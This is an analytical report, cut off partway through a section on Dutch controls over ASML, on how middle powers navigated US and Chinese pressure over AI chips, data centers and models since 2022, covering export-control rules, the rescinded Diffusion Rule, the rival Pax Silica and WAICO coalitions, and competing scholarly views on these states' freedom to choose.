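# How middle powers sided between the United States and China on AI chips, data centers and models since 2022

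## What states were asked to choose: chips, data centers and models since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the chips that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips. Much of the supply was outside the United States. A Dutch company builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, a Taiwanese company manufactures most leading AI chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and data centers in Southeast Asia rent out computers that Chinese customers could not import. The United States has therefore pressed other governments to adopt its restrictions and to guard the chips they buy. Since 2025 it has also urged them to build their AI on American technology. China has courted many of the same governments with trade, finance and AI models that anyone may download.

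Most of these governments are middle powers, meaning states with real economic, technical or resource weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. The New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* gives as examples the Netherlands, for its chip-equipment industry, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, for their sovereign wealth. In foreign policy, alignment means siding with one power on a given matter, and is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems. Hedging means giving something up to keep useful ties with both powers, as insurance against depending on either. A state that trades with both because neither objects is therefore not hedging. The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee gave a standard account of hedging in a 2008 article on how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. He described it as deliberately pursuing policies that counteract one another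 when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain.

### From lithography machine to model

AI models depend on a long production chain that begins with lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. Older immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has used this method to reach the 7-nanometer generation and, reportedly, the 5-nanometer generation at low yields and high cost. Japan's Tokyo Electron sells machines that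 etch wafers and deposit new layers on them, competing with American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Esposito and Sergi consider this equipment perhaps the truest chokepoint in the contest, meaning a stage of production that so few firms or states control that they can deny it to others.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory layers beside the processor. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has five stacks, and the H200 of 2024 has six of a more advanced kind, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's HBM.

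Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative, but supply is small. IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would reach 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed Huawei's 2025 production was double the highest public estimate and still put its total computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's, falling to 4 percent in 2026. Both sources favor tight export controls, and their figures are projections. Even so, the figures suggest that Huawei has very little to sell abroad while demand at home goes unmet, which limits what Beijing can offer a state that turns down American chips.

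Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that American and Chinese cloud companies run most of this infrastructure. But these companies need land, electricity and capital, and a state with no chip industry may have plenty of these. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, according to Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

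Training uses this equipment to produce a model, which is a file of numerical parameters called weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Users can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on any suitable computer. The New Lines Institute describes the United States as the leader in high-end computing and frontier models, and China as the leader in open-weight models, hardware manufacturing and adapting AI to practical uses.

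### Three choices, often with different answers

Since different countries hold different stages of the chain, siding with Washington or Beijing breaks down into three decisions.

One choice is whether to copy American export controls, which forbid sending a listed good or technology abroad without a government licence. This choice falls mainly on states whose companies sell something that China cannot easily replace, above all the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the Dutch government lets ASML make a sale that the United States forbids, the company gains a customer and the American restriction loses much of its effect.

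Another choice is whose chips, cloud services and data centers a state will accept on its territory, and on what conditions. Gulf monarchies, India, Kazakhstan and the trading states of Southeast Asia face this choice as buyers and hosts. American chips come with limits on who may use them, and sometimes with demands about Chinese equipment or shareholders.

The choice of models is the hardest of the three for a government to make for its country, because ministries, banks and start-ups each pick their own, and downloaded models don't go through customs. A country can therefore copy American export controls, fill its data centers with Nvidia chips and still run Chinese models on them.

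### American rules from 2022 to 2024

The American export controls of October 2022 required licences for sending advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They reached foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. Because chip factories everywhere use American tools, a chip can need an American licence to be shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai, even though it never enters the United States. JD Supra's *Closing the Loopholes*, a legal commentary, counts three new rules of this type in the 2022 package, covering certain foreign-made chips, foreign-made parts for supercomputers, and goods bound for 28 named organizations.

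A year later, on October 17, 2023, Washington announced rules that extended chip licensing to dozens of countries outside China. It was concerned about diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt, Vietnam, Mongolia, Kazakhstan and the other Central Asian republics among the countries covered. The same package widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips beyond China and Macau, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. From then on, a Gulf government that wanted a large AI data center needed a decision by American officials.

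In December 2024 the Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls and applied new foreign direct product rules to chipmaking equipment built outside the United States. It exempted equipment shipped from certain countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had both adopted their own equipment controls. A state that copied American controls could thus keep its exporters under its own licensing office. The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill, would put more pressure on allies to adopt similar controls.

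### The Diffusion Rule and its arithmetic

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American attempt to govern the world's chip trade. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Its aim, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

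The AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Tier 1 contained the United States and 18 partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could obtain chips almost freely. Tier 3 contained Macau and the states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, whose applications officials would refuse by default. Tier 2 contained every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members. Harithas infers that Washington looked for both loyalty and export enforcement as strict as its own when choosing Tier 1 countries.

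Each Tier 2 country received a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 carries out about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The cap then works out as

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

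Harithas gives almost the same figure, 49,901 H100s, and values them at roughly $1.25 billion. That is about twice as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and the H100 is faster than those chips. But the cap was on total performance, so it allowed fewer of the newer chips. By Harithas's conversion, it allowed 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of the later GB300s.

Buyers could get chips beyond the national cap in several ways, most of which tied them more closely to Washington. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States formal assurances. A single customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the cap. A Tier 2 company could apply for its own authorization to import roughly 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, if it met strict security standards and showed that it was cutting its dependence on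 Chinese suppliers. Large American cloud companies could build abroad without a national cap, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent of it in any one Tier 2 country.

Harithas suggested that Tier 2 states, besides moving closer to Washington or Beijing, might build modest AI industries of their own that were good enough for most purposes and independent of both. Harithas also noted that American controls gave Tier 2 developers a reason to favor open-weight models, the kind in which China leads, because the controls covered closed models above a certain size trained on controlled chips but exempted open-weight ones.

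These predictions were never tested, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status." The bureau had only told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, though many accounts date the formal repeal to that day.

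### Ascend chips, the export drive and the H200

On the same day, the bureau issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), its first announcement treated the use of these chips anywhere in the world as a violation of American export controls. The bureau replaced the announcement within days, on May 16 according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The new text mentioned only the risks of using Chinese chips, which softened the tone more than the legal position. In a later alert, *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), Crowell & Moring still interpreted the guidance as forbidding anyone, American or foreign, to use or sell the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because Huawei probably obtained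 these chips by breaking American controls and American law prohibits dealing in goods involved in such a breach. A data center company in Malaysia or the Gulf that installs Ascend chips therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

After warning states against Chinese hardware, the United States began promoting its own. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 made it American policy to spread the country's AI technology and standards abroad. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, proposed exporting the entire American "tech stack" of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The offer had grown by the time American officials presented it at a summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists new financing from several American agencies,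 a fund at the World Bank, technical volunteers, and the inclusion of partner countries' own AI companies in the American export packages. The officials called this "real AI sovereignty," meaning that a country would own and use the best available technology without trying to make all of it at home. The New Lines Institute objects that American officials assumed other states would accept a complete American package and treat the choice between the two powers as exclusive. It finds that neither assumption has held among middle powers.

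In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which IFP rated as almost six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. A January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and, IFP notes, a comparable AMD chip. Esposito and Sergi list the conditions: third-party testing in the United States before export, a cap on shipments to China at 50 percent of domestic US sales, and a 25 percent tariff.

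Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The obstacle was their own government, which reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving. The American decision to license the sales still mattered to third countries, because American diplomats had asked allies to give up sales to China for security reasons, and now an American company could make them while the US Treasury took a share. Chatham House argues that such reversals leave supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan even for the medium term.

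### The rule for third countries in late 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. The administration circulated a draft in early 2026 but withdrew it within weeks, so the Diffusion Rule remained law, though nobody enforced it, until November 19, 2026. On that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and repealed the rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and tiers. As of late 2026, no cap limited how many chips a country could import, but two narrower controls applied, one based on the destination and the other on the customer.

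The destination-based control restored the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf, Central Asia and the other listed regions. It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. In those five countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data center in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need, which gives the host country a reason to prefer American operators.

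The control by customer applies everywhere, including the Netherlands and Japan. It closes a gap that dated from 2009, when the bureau decided that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert by Wiley, traces this position through later opinions and concludes that before November 2026 a data center in a third country could lawfully serve customers barred from receiving the chips themselves. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

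An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed state. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centers count as one, and that the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains in place. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

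| States | Destination licence from October 2023 | Place in the Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Destination licence from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | No | Tier 1 | No |
| India | No | Tier 2 | No |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar, Kazakhstan | Yes | Tier 2 | Yes |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No | Tier 2 | Yes, except for buyers with an American parent |
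| China | Yes, since October 2022 | Tier 3 | Yes, with case-by-case review for the H200 |

Earlier rules had mostly threatened companies, but the bureau also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system.

### What China can offer or withhold

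China's influence comes mostly from outside the market for advanced chips. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A licensing system for rare earths, on hold under a truce with Washington, would let Beijing decide which foreign companies receive them. China can also open or close its own market, on which equipment makers have come to rely. Esposito and Sergi note that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the following year. Chinese state banks lend for telecommunications networks and other digital projects abroad under the Digital Silk Road program. Open-weight models are the cheapest of these tools, since foreign developers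 can build on them, as the New Lines Institute points out, without a Chinese company operating in their country. Washington has also founded the supply-chain coalition Pax Silica for its partners, and Beijing has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai for its own.

### Five questions for each state

Few governments announce that they have picked a side, and official statements are a poor guide to those that have. Five questions make one state's conduct comparable with another's:

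1. Who asked the state to do what?
2. What did they threaten or offer?
3. What did the state do?
4. What did it keep with the other power?
5. What did it pay?

Separating the request from the threat is useful because a government may do what Washington wants for its own reasons, in which case compliance is little evidence of American pressure. Laws, licences, shipments and signed contracts are the best evidence of what a state did. Announcements of data center investments are weaker evidence, since a project can wait years for its chips. The ties a state kept with the other power help show whether it was hedging or aligning, and the answer can differ between export controls, infrastructure and models. The resulting harm may include lost sales, a forced sale of shares, retaliation by the other power or a long wait for a licence. This harm is often the hardest part to establish, because a company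 that loses Chinese orders may have been about to lose them to a Chinese competitor anyway.

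## Four views of how much freedom these states have

Analysts broadly agree on which countries make the machines, chips and models, but they disagree about how much choice this leaves a government in Abu Dhabi, Seoul or Jakarta. Most of their answers fall into four groups. The leverage view is that both powers need these states and must bargain with them. The dependence view is that a state without advanced chips or frontier models (the most capable models of the day) has only the access that Washington and Beijing allow. The exclusivity view, held by the US State Department, is that Washington cannot trust a partner with shared technology if that partner is tied to China, so states must choose. The layered view is that governments pick suppliers separately for chips, cloud services and models, so talk of "sides" is misleading.

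### The leverage view: both powers need these states

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing has to court third countries because it is trying to build an alternative coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies. He thinks this gives power to what he calls "swing countries," according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne.

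A swing country has leverage as long as each power believes it might side with the other. The argument therefore fits Kazakhstan or Indonesia much better than a treaty ally such as Japan, and the leverage fades once a state commits itself. Having scarce resources to sell also strengthens a state's position. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity at a time when data centers have become politically contentious in the United States, and Indonesia has nickel and copper. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* counts Brazil, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye among other states whose leverage has grown, though it refers to leverage in world affairs generally. According to Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the US lead in frontier AI gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking period in which to shape how the technology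 spreads. That urgency allows the states Washington wants to win over to ask for more.

Douglas Rediker, also at Brookings, makes a different case for advanced economies that are already close to Washington. In *Middle power AI agency* (2026), he concedes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone. But American industry relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics, wafers, materials and high-bandwidth memory, just as they rely on American processors, models and cloud services. All of them have a reason for restraint because a break would hurt them all. If these economies also pooled money and purchasing, they could keep a working alternative at enough layers of the technology to depend on one supplier without becoming politically subordinate. Rediker calls this "modular sovereignty."

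Much of the money could come from existing government budgets. Public authorities in the European Union buy roughly €2 trillion of services, works and supplies a year. Half of one percent of that would equal the €10 billion maximum in public funds planned for the EU's AI "gigafactories," which are very large computing sites.

Rediker points out several of the plan's large gaps. A serious joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Rediker proposes starting with Noetra, a Japanese venture in AI for robots and factories, but it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so would remain exposed to American decisions. He also expects Washington to react, perhaps by attaching licence conditions to chips, tightening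 the terms of cloud contracts, using security ties to discourage members, or invoking Section 232, an American law that permits trade restrictions on national security grounds.

Rediker advises these economies not to use their machines and memory to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leverage held in reserve may deter Washington from cutting a partner off, but it is unlikely to win the partner much that Washington does not already want to give. An episode from 2019 suggests that the advice is sound, because using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to do without the supplier. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recalls that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. Liu still thinks chokepoints can give middle powers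 influence, provided that a few states with complementary strengths combine them in small coalitions based on trust.

Forethought, a research group concerned with superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, makes a more drastic version of the argument. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first and, by default, to leave every other economy far behind. Its plan for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan relies on the United States needing their help to beat China. By this reasoning, their leverage lasts only while the race is undecided.

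### The dependence view: access by permission

In 2026 the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version for the public. Washington also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later lifted the restrictions on both companies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes the episode as a reminder that much of the world has access to frontier AI only as long as the US government allows it. Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rediker's paper, adds that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

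The ban and its reversal can be interpreted in two ways. Partner governments lost a service overnight and could not prevent it, as the dependence view predicts. But Washington reversed the ban, which was hard to sustain because it also shut out American customers.

Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had set out the underlying argument a year earlier in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). A middle power may look for a niche in the supply chain, spread AI through its own economy or exploit its data and natural resources. All these strategies require computing power, model weights and access to advanced systems. Middle powers control none of these, so their access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. This is accurate for most middle powers but overstated for the Netherlands and South Korea,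 whose companies make products essential to producing AI chips.

In Leicht's account, how much this dependence constrains a middle power varies with what the great powers want from AI. If they treat it mainly as a weapon, they will keep the best systems for trusted partners, and a middle power must pick a patron. If they treat it more like oil, a state needs only enough revenue to buy it and can balance between sellers. The hardest case for a middle power is when Washington restricts its systems while Beijing sells cheaply. A government must then choose between costly access to the best systems and cheaper second-best ones, without knowing whether the best will prove essential. American policy in 2026 treated AI partly like oil and partly as a weapon, with an export drive in February and a cut-off in June.

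Other writers describe the condition more starkly. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* calls it the "N−2 problem", because in a world of N states only two can try to build every layer of AI themselves, and either can exploit the dependence of the other N−2 with little or no warning. The institute compares this to other countries' dependence on the dollar, but considers dependence on AI more serious, partly because it reaches into the routine work of public administration. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) treats AI as worsening an older weakness, since smaller nations were dangerously dependent before it arrived.

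### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues expect dependence to be more severe in some futures than in others. They sort these futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium," their term for the gap between the leading models and low-cost substitutes, including open-source models.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
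| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the worst of these for a state with nothing to bargain with. In it, one company or a few develop systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and the leading laboratories learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. As the models gain cyber and military uses, security agencies press to limit who may have them. Allies lobby for privileged access, perhaps for their government agencies alone, and the world divides into countries with access and countries without it. The authors think the June restrictions show the beginnings of such a regime.

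If the gap stays large but progress is slower, exclusion still hurts, but a government has more time to negotiate or adapt. If the gap is small, a state that loses an American model can download another that is nearly as good, so Washington loses much of its hold over that state. How well a country uses AI then matters most, and this is more urgent if progress is fast. The paper warns that the two variables are linked, because scaling up computing power may produce both rapid progress and a larger lead, and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

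Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Washington has shown it will restrict foreign access, as in Chokepoint World. But in September 2026 Rediker described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap, which implies a small premium.

The Carnegie paper comes closer to the leverage view than its starting point suggests. It finds that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Its example of a good bet is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, which also shows how long such a position takes to build. A government without one today cannot count on having one by the next cut-off. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that these states focus instead on adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, where middle powers can compete and even lead. That plan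 would make a country richer and better run, but it would also make losing access to frontier AI more painful.

### The exclusivity view, and Beijing's reply

In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that the State Department had said countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence." "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The obvious target is WAICO, China's rival organization.

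The concerns behind American export controls supply the statement's missing premises. Advanced AI may bring a decisive military advantage, for instance in cyberattack. Technology shared with a partner can leak to China through smuggled chips, espionage or poorly protected data centers. A government with close ties to China offers more routes for leaks and has less reason to close them. Washington should therefore share its best technology only with states that have given up such ties. If Washington followed this logic, Leicht writes, a partner would have to show that the United States would lose a lot by cutting it off, and that it can run secure data centers, enforce export-control laws and guard model weights.

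BCG (2026), a consultancy, reaches a similar conclusion on commercial grounds. The United States and China are each building AI technology that depends less on the other, which makes the two sets of technology increasingly incompatible. Governments and companies may then have to choose between them sooner than they expect, whatever diplomats demand of them.

The premises about leaks support strict security more clearly than they support a ban on joining other organizations, because a country can guard its data centers well and still send a delegation to Shanghai. The phrase "a competing vision" makes the test political, and the word "substantively" lets Washington decide who fails it. The United States has also weakened its own argument by licensing H200 chips for sale to China. But the State Department, unlike academic writers on the subject, can make its view come true by denying chips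 or financing to states that refuse to choose, so its statement is better understood as a condition than as a forecast.

Beijing replies that cooperation on AI should be open to all. Its embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that the two powers should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that "AI should not be owned by major countries." According to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), China describes WAICO as an intergovernmental organization that upholds the UN Charter and works by consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits. President Xi Jinping has called it China's answer on behalf of the Global South. He has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, a weather system for 30 countries, and application centers with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association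 of Southeast Asian Nations. This appeals most to countries that American rules have put in a lower tier or made subject to licence requirements, since they have the most to lose if AI cooperation is limited to closed groups.

Openness is also easy for Beijing, because anyone can already download the leading Chinese models and Huawei has few chips to ration. Chan attributes the difference in tone between the two capitals largely to China's need for partners. China has been less open with scarce goods it does control, such as rare earths. Still, China's stated terms allow a government to join WAICO and keep its American partnerships, so the explicit demand to choose comes from Washington.

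### The layered view: one supplier at a time

Shkurti Özdemir (2026) writes in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that power in AI comes from managing dependencies at every level, from critical minerals to legal norms, and not from choosing sides. Holders of this view give up on self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government should map what it depends on at each layer, act where it realistically can, diversify its suppliers and insist on technical standards that let it move its data and systems elsewhere.

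Governments can restrict hardware supply chains, but software still crosses borders easily, so García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, considers a clean break between the American and Chinese systems impossible. India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer to developing countries, according to Dhanani (2026) in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*. A country may therefore combine American chips with a Chinese model and an Indian public-service platform, and a label such as "pro-American" would describe only part of what it does.

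The fullest treatment of the options is Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which recommends four strategies.

| Strategy | What the state does | Examples | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize | Concentrates on one part of the supply chain until others cannot do without it | Netherlands (ASML), Taiwan (TSMC) | Large investments in a guess about future technology; foreign buyers may acquire the company |
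| Align | Commits to one power's technology in return for access, investment and security | UAE, with the United States | Little room to move if that power's priorities change; exclusion from the rival's technology and markets |
| Share | Pools computing power, research and purchasing with other states | European Union | Members must trust and discipline one another, and most still rely on American cloud companies |
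| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with domestic systems where independence is essential | Japan, Singapore | High demands on expertise; possible suspicion from American, Chinese and European partners alike |

Specializing and sharing are ways to acquire the leverage that Chan and Rediker describe, while hedging matches the layered view. Chatham House notes that open-weight models make hedging easier, because a country can adapt several of them to its own language without relying on one company. It considers foreign open models much better for a middle power than foreign closed ones, though still a form of dependence. Hedging remains demanding because officials must write purchasing rules that prevent any supplier from locking them in, and engineers must make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic software work together. Lock-in can also develop unnoticed as staff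 learn one company's tools and data accumulate in its formats.

Chatham House's main example of hedging is Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank and invests in Japanese-language models. This diversification protects Japan if US policy changes. But none of the suppliers named is Chinese, so on this evidence Japan is not hedging in the sense of keeping ties with both powers at some sacrifice.

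The layers also depend on one another. A supplier that dominates one layer can attach conditions to the others. The Diffusion Rule, for example, required companies seeking large chip allocations to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. A state also needs at least two credible sellers to have a choice, and only one company sells EUV machines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* measures market size, supply and technical capability layer by layer, and predicts that middle powers will have trouble making credible claims to sovereignty in parts of the chain. The layered view is therefore more convincing for models and applications than for advanced chips.

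### What evidence would decide between them

The views make different predictions on five points. One is whether a state that controls a chokepoint can refuse Washington. Evidence for the leverage view would be a state whose company is the only supplier of a machine turning down an American request and suffering little for it. Evidence for the dependence view would be the state giving way after a threat. The result could well fall in between, with the state delaying, shortening the list of restricted goods or keeping licensing decisions for itself. That would suggest it can influence the terms of the policy but not its direction. The test is harder to interpret because the foreign direct product rule often lets Washington block a foreign sale by itself, so a government that agrees to restrict exports may only be choosing its own controls over American ones.

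Large deliveries of American chips test whether Washington can obtain exclusivity in return. If the buyers remove Chinese equipment, end Chinese shareholdings and turn away Chinese customers throughout their economies, the exclusivity view is right about what Washington can obtain. The layered view is better supported if they make these changes only in the data centers that hold the chips and keep using Chinese networks and services elsewhere. In either case, a state has used leverage if it gave up ties it valued little and got chips that its neighbors were still waiting for.

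Whether countries with American chips also use American models is a separate question, and usage is better evidence on it than contracts. If most American chips abroad ran American models when users had a real alternative, that would support the exclusivity view. Widespread use of Chinese open-weight models on the same chips would confirm García-Herrero's point about porous software. It would also weaken the dependence view, because a state that can switch models has less to fear from a repeat of June 2026.

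If China regularly and severely punishes states that side with Washington, both powers are forcing a choice, and these states have less freedom than the leverage and layered views suggest. Restraint is harder to interpret. Beijing may hold back because it needs the state's goods or goodwill, as Chan's argument implies, but it may also have lost little or be saving its strongest measures for Washington. The most informative cases are those in which a state clearly harmed a Chinese interest and Beijing had an obvious way to retaliate.

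Finally, Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO in the summer of 2026. If states like it remain in both for years and still receive American chips and Chinese investment, the State Department's condition is a bluff or has many exceptions. An expulsion, a withdrawal under pressure or an unannounced halt to chip licences would support the exclusivity view. But Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration, so a state could remain in both simply because neither requires much of it, which makes the flow of chips and money a better measure than membership.

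### Telling pressure from shared interest

A state may do what Washington wants because it wants the same thing, which is a difficulty for all five tests. Rediker worries a good deal about subordination to the United States, but still advises middle powers to work within Pax Silica where interests converge, such as on supply-chain resilience and protection against Chinese coercion. Chatham House says that alignment may be a strategic choice rather than a surrender, and that the UAE used its capital, energy and location to obtain substantial concessions. A Dutch or Japanese minister may sincerely believe that China's army should not have better chips, and in that case nobody learns how Washington would have treated a refusal.

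Official explanations do not establish how freely a government acted. A government that gave in to an ally prefers to present the restriction as its own security judgment, and one that wanted the restriction all along may find it convenient to let Beijing blame Washington.

The order of events is more useful for telling shared interest from pressure. If a ministry was drafting a measure before American officials asked for it, shared interest is the more likely explanation, while a reversal soon after a threat suggests pressure. The details of the measure also help, since a state acting on its own judgment has little reason to copy an American list item by item or to seek delays and exemptions. The best evidence comes when Washington drops a restriction. A government that keeps its equivalent probably believes in it, unless it fears that Washington will reinstate its own.

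These signs can mislead, because a dependent state may comply before anyone asks. Its officials know which licences they need and what would endanger them, so no threat appears in the record. A government may also share the American aim but resent the timetable, in which case pressure explains the timing and scope of a measure but not why the government adopted it. A state that keeps its Chinese equipment may have resisted American pressure, or may never have faced any over that equipment.

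## Whether a state that makes essential equipment can refuse Washington: the Netherlands

From 2019 to 2025, the Dutch government repeatedly tightened its controls on ASML's sales to China, each time after Washington had asked or acted first. It did so even though the Netherlands should be the middle power best able to refuse an American request, since the factories that make Nvidia's chips need ASML's EUV machines. The government didn't openly oppose an American demand until 2026, when Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would restrict many more of ASML's machines and the maintenance of machines already in China.

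### Dutch controls from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It did this by not renewing an export licence, which required no new law. American rules at the time generally did not cover a foreign machine bound for China if American parts made up 25% or less of its value, so Washington needed Dutch cooperation. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which ASML could still sell them.

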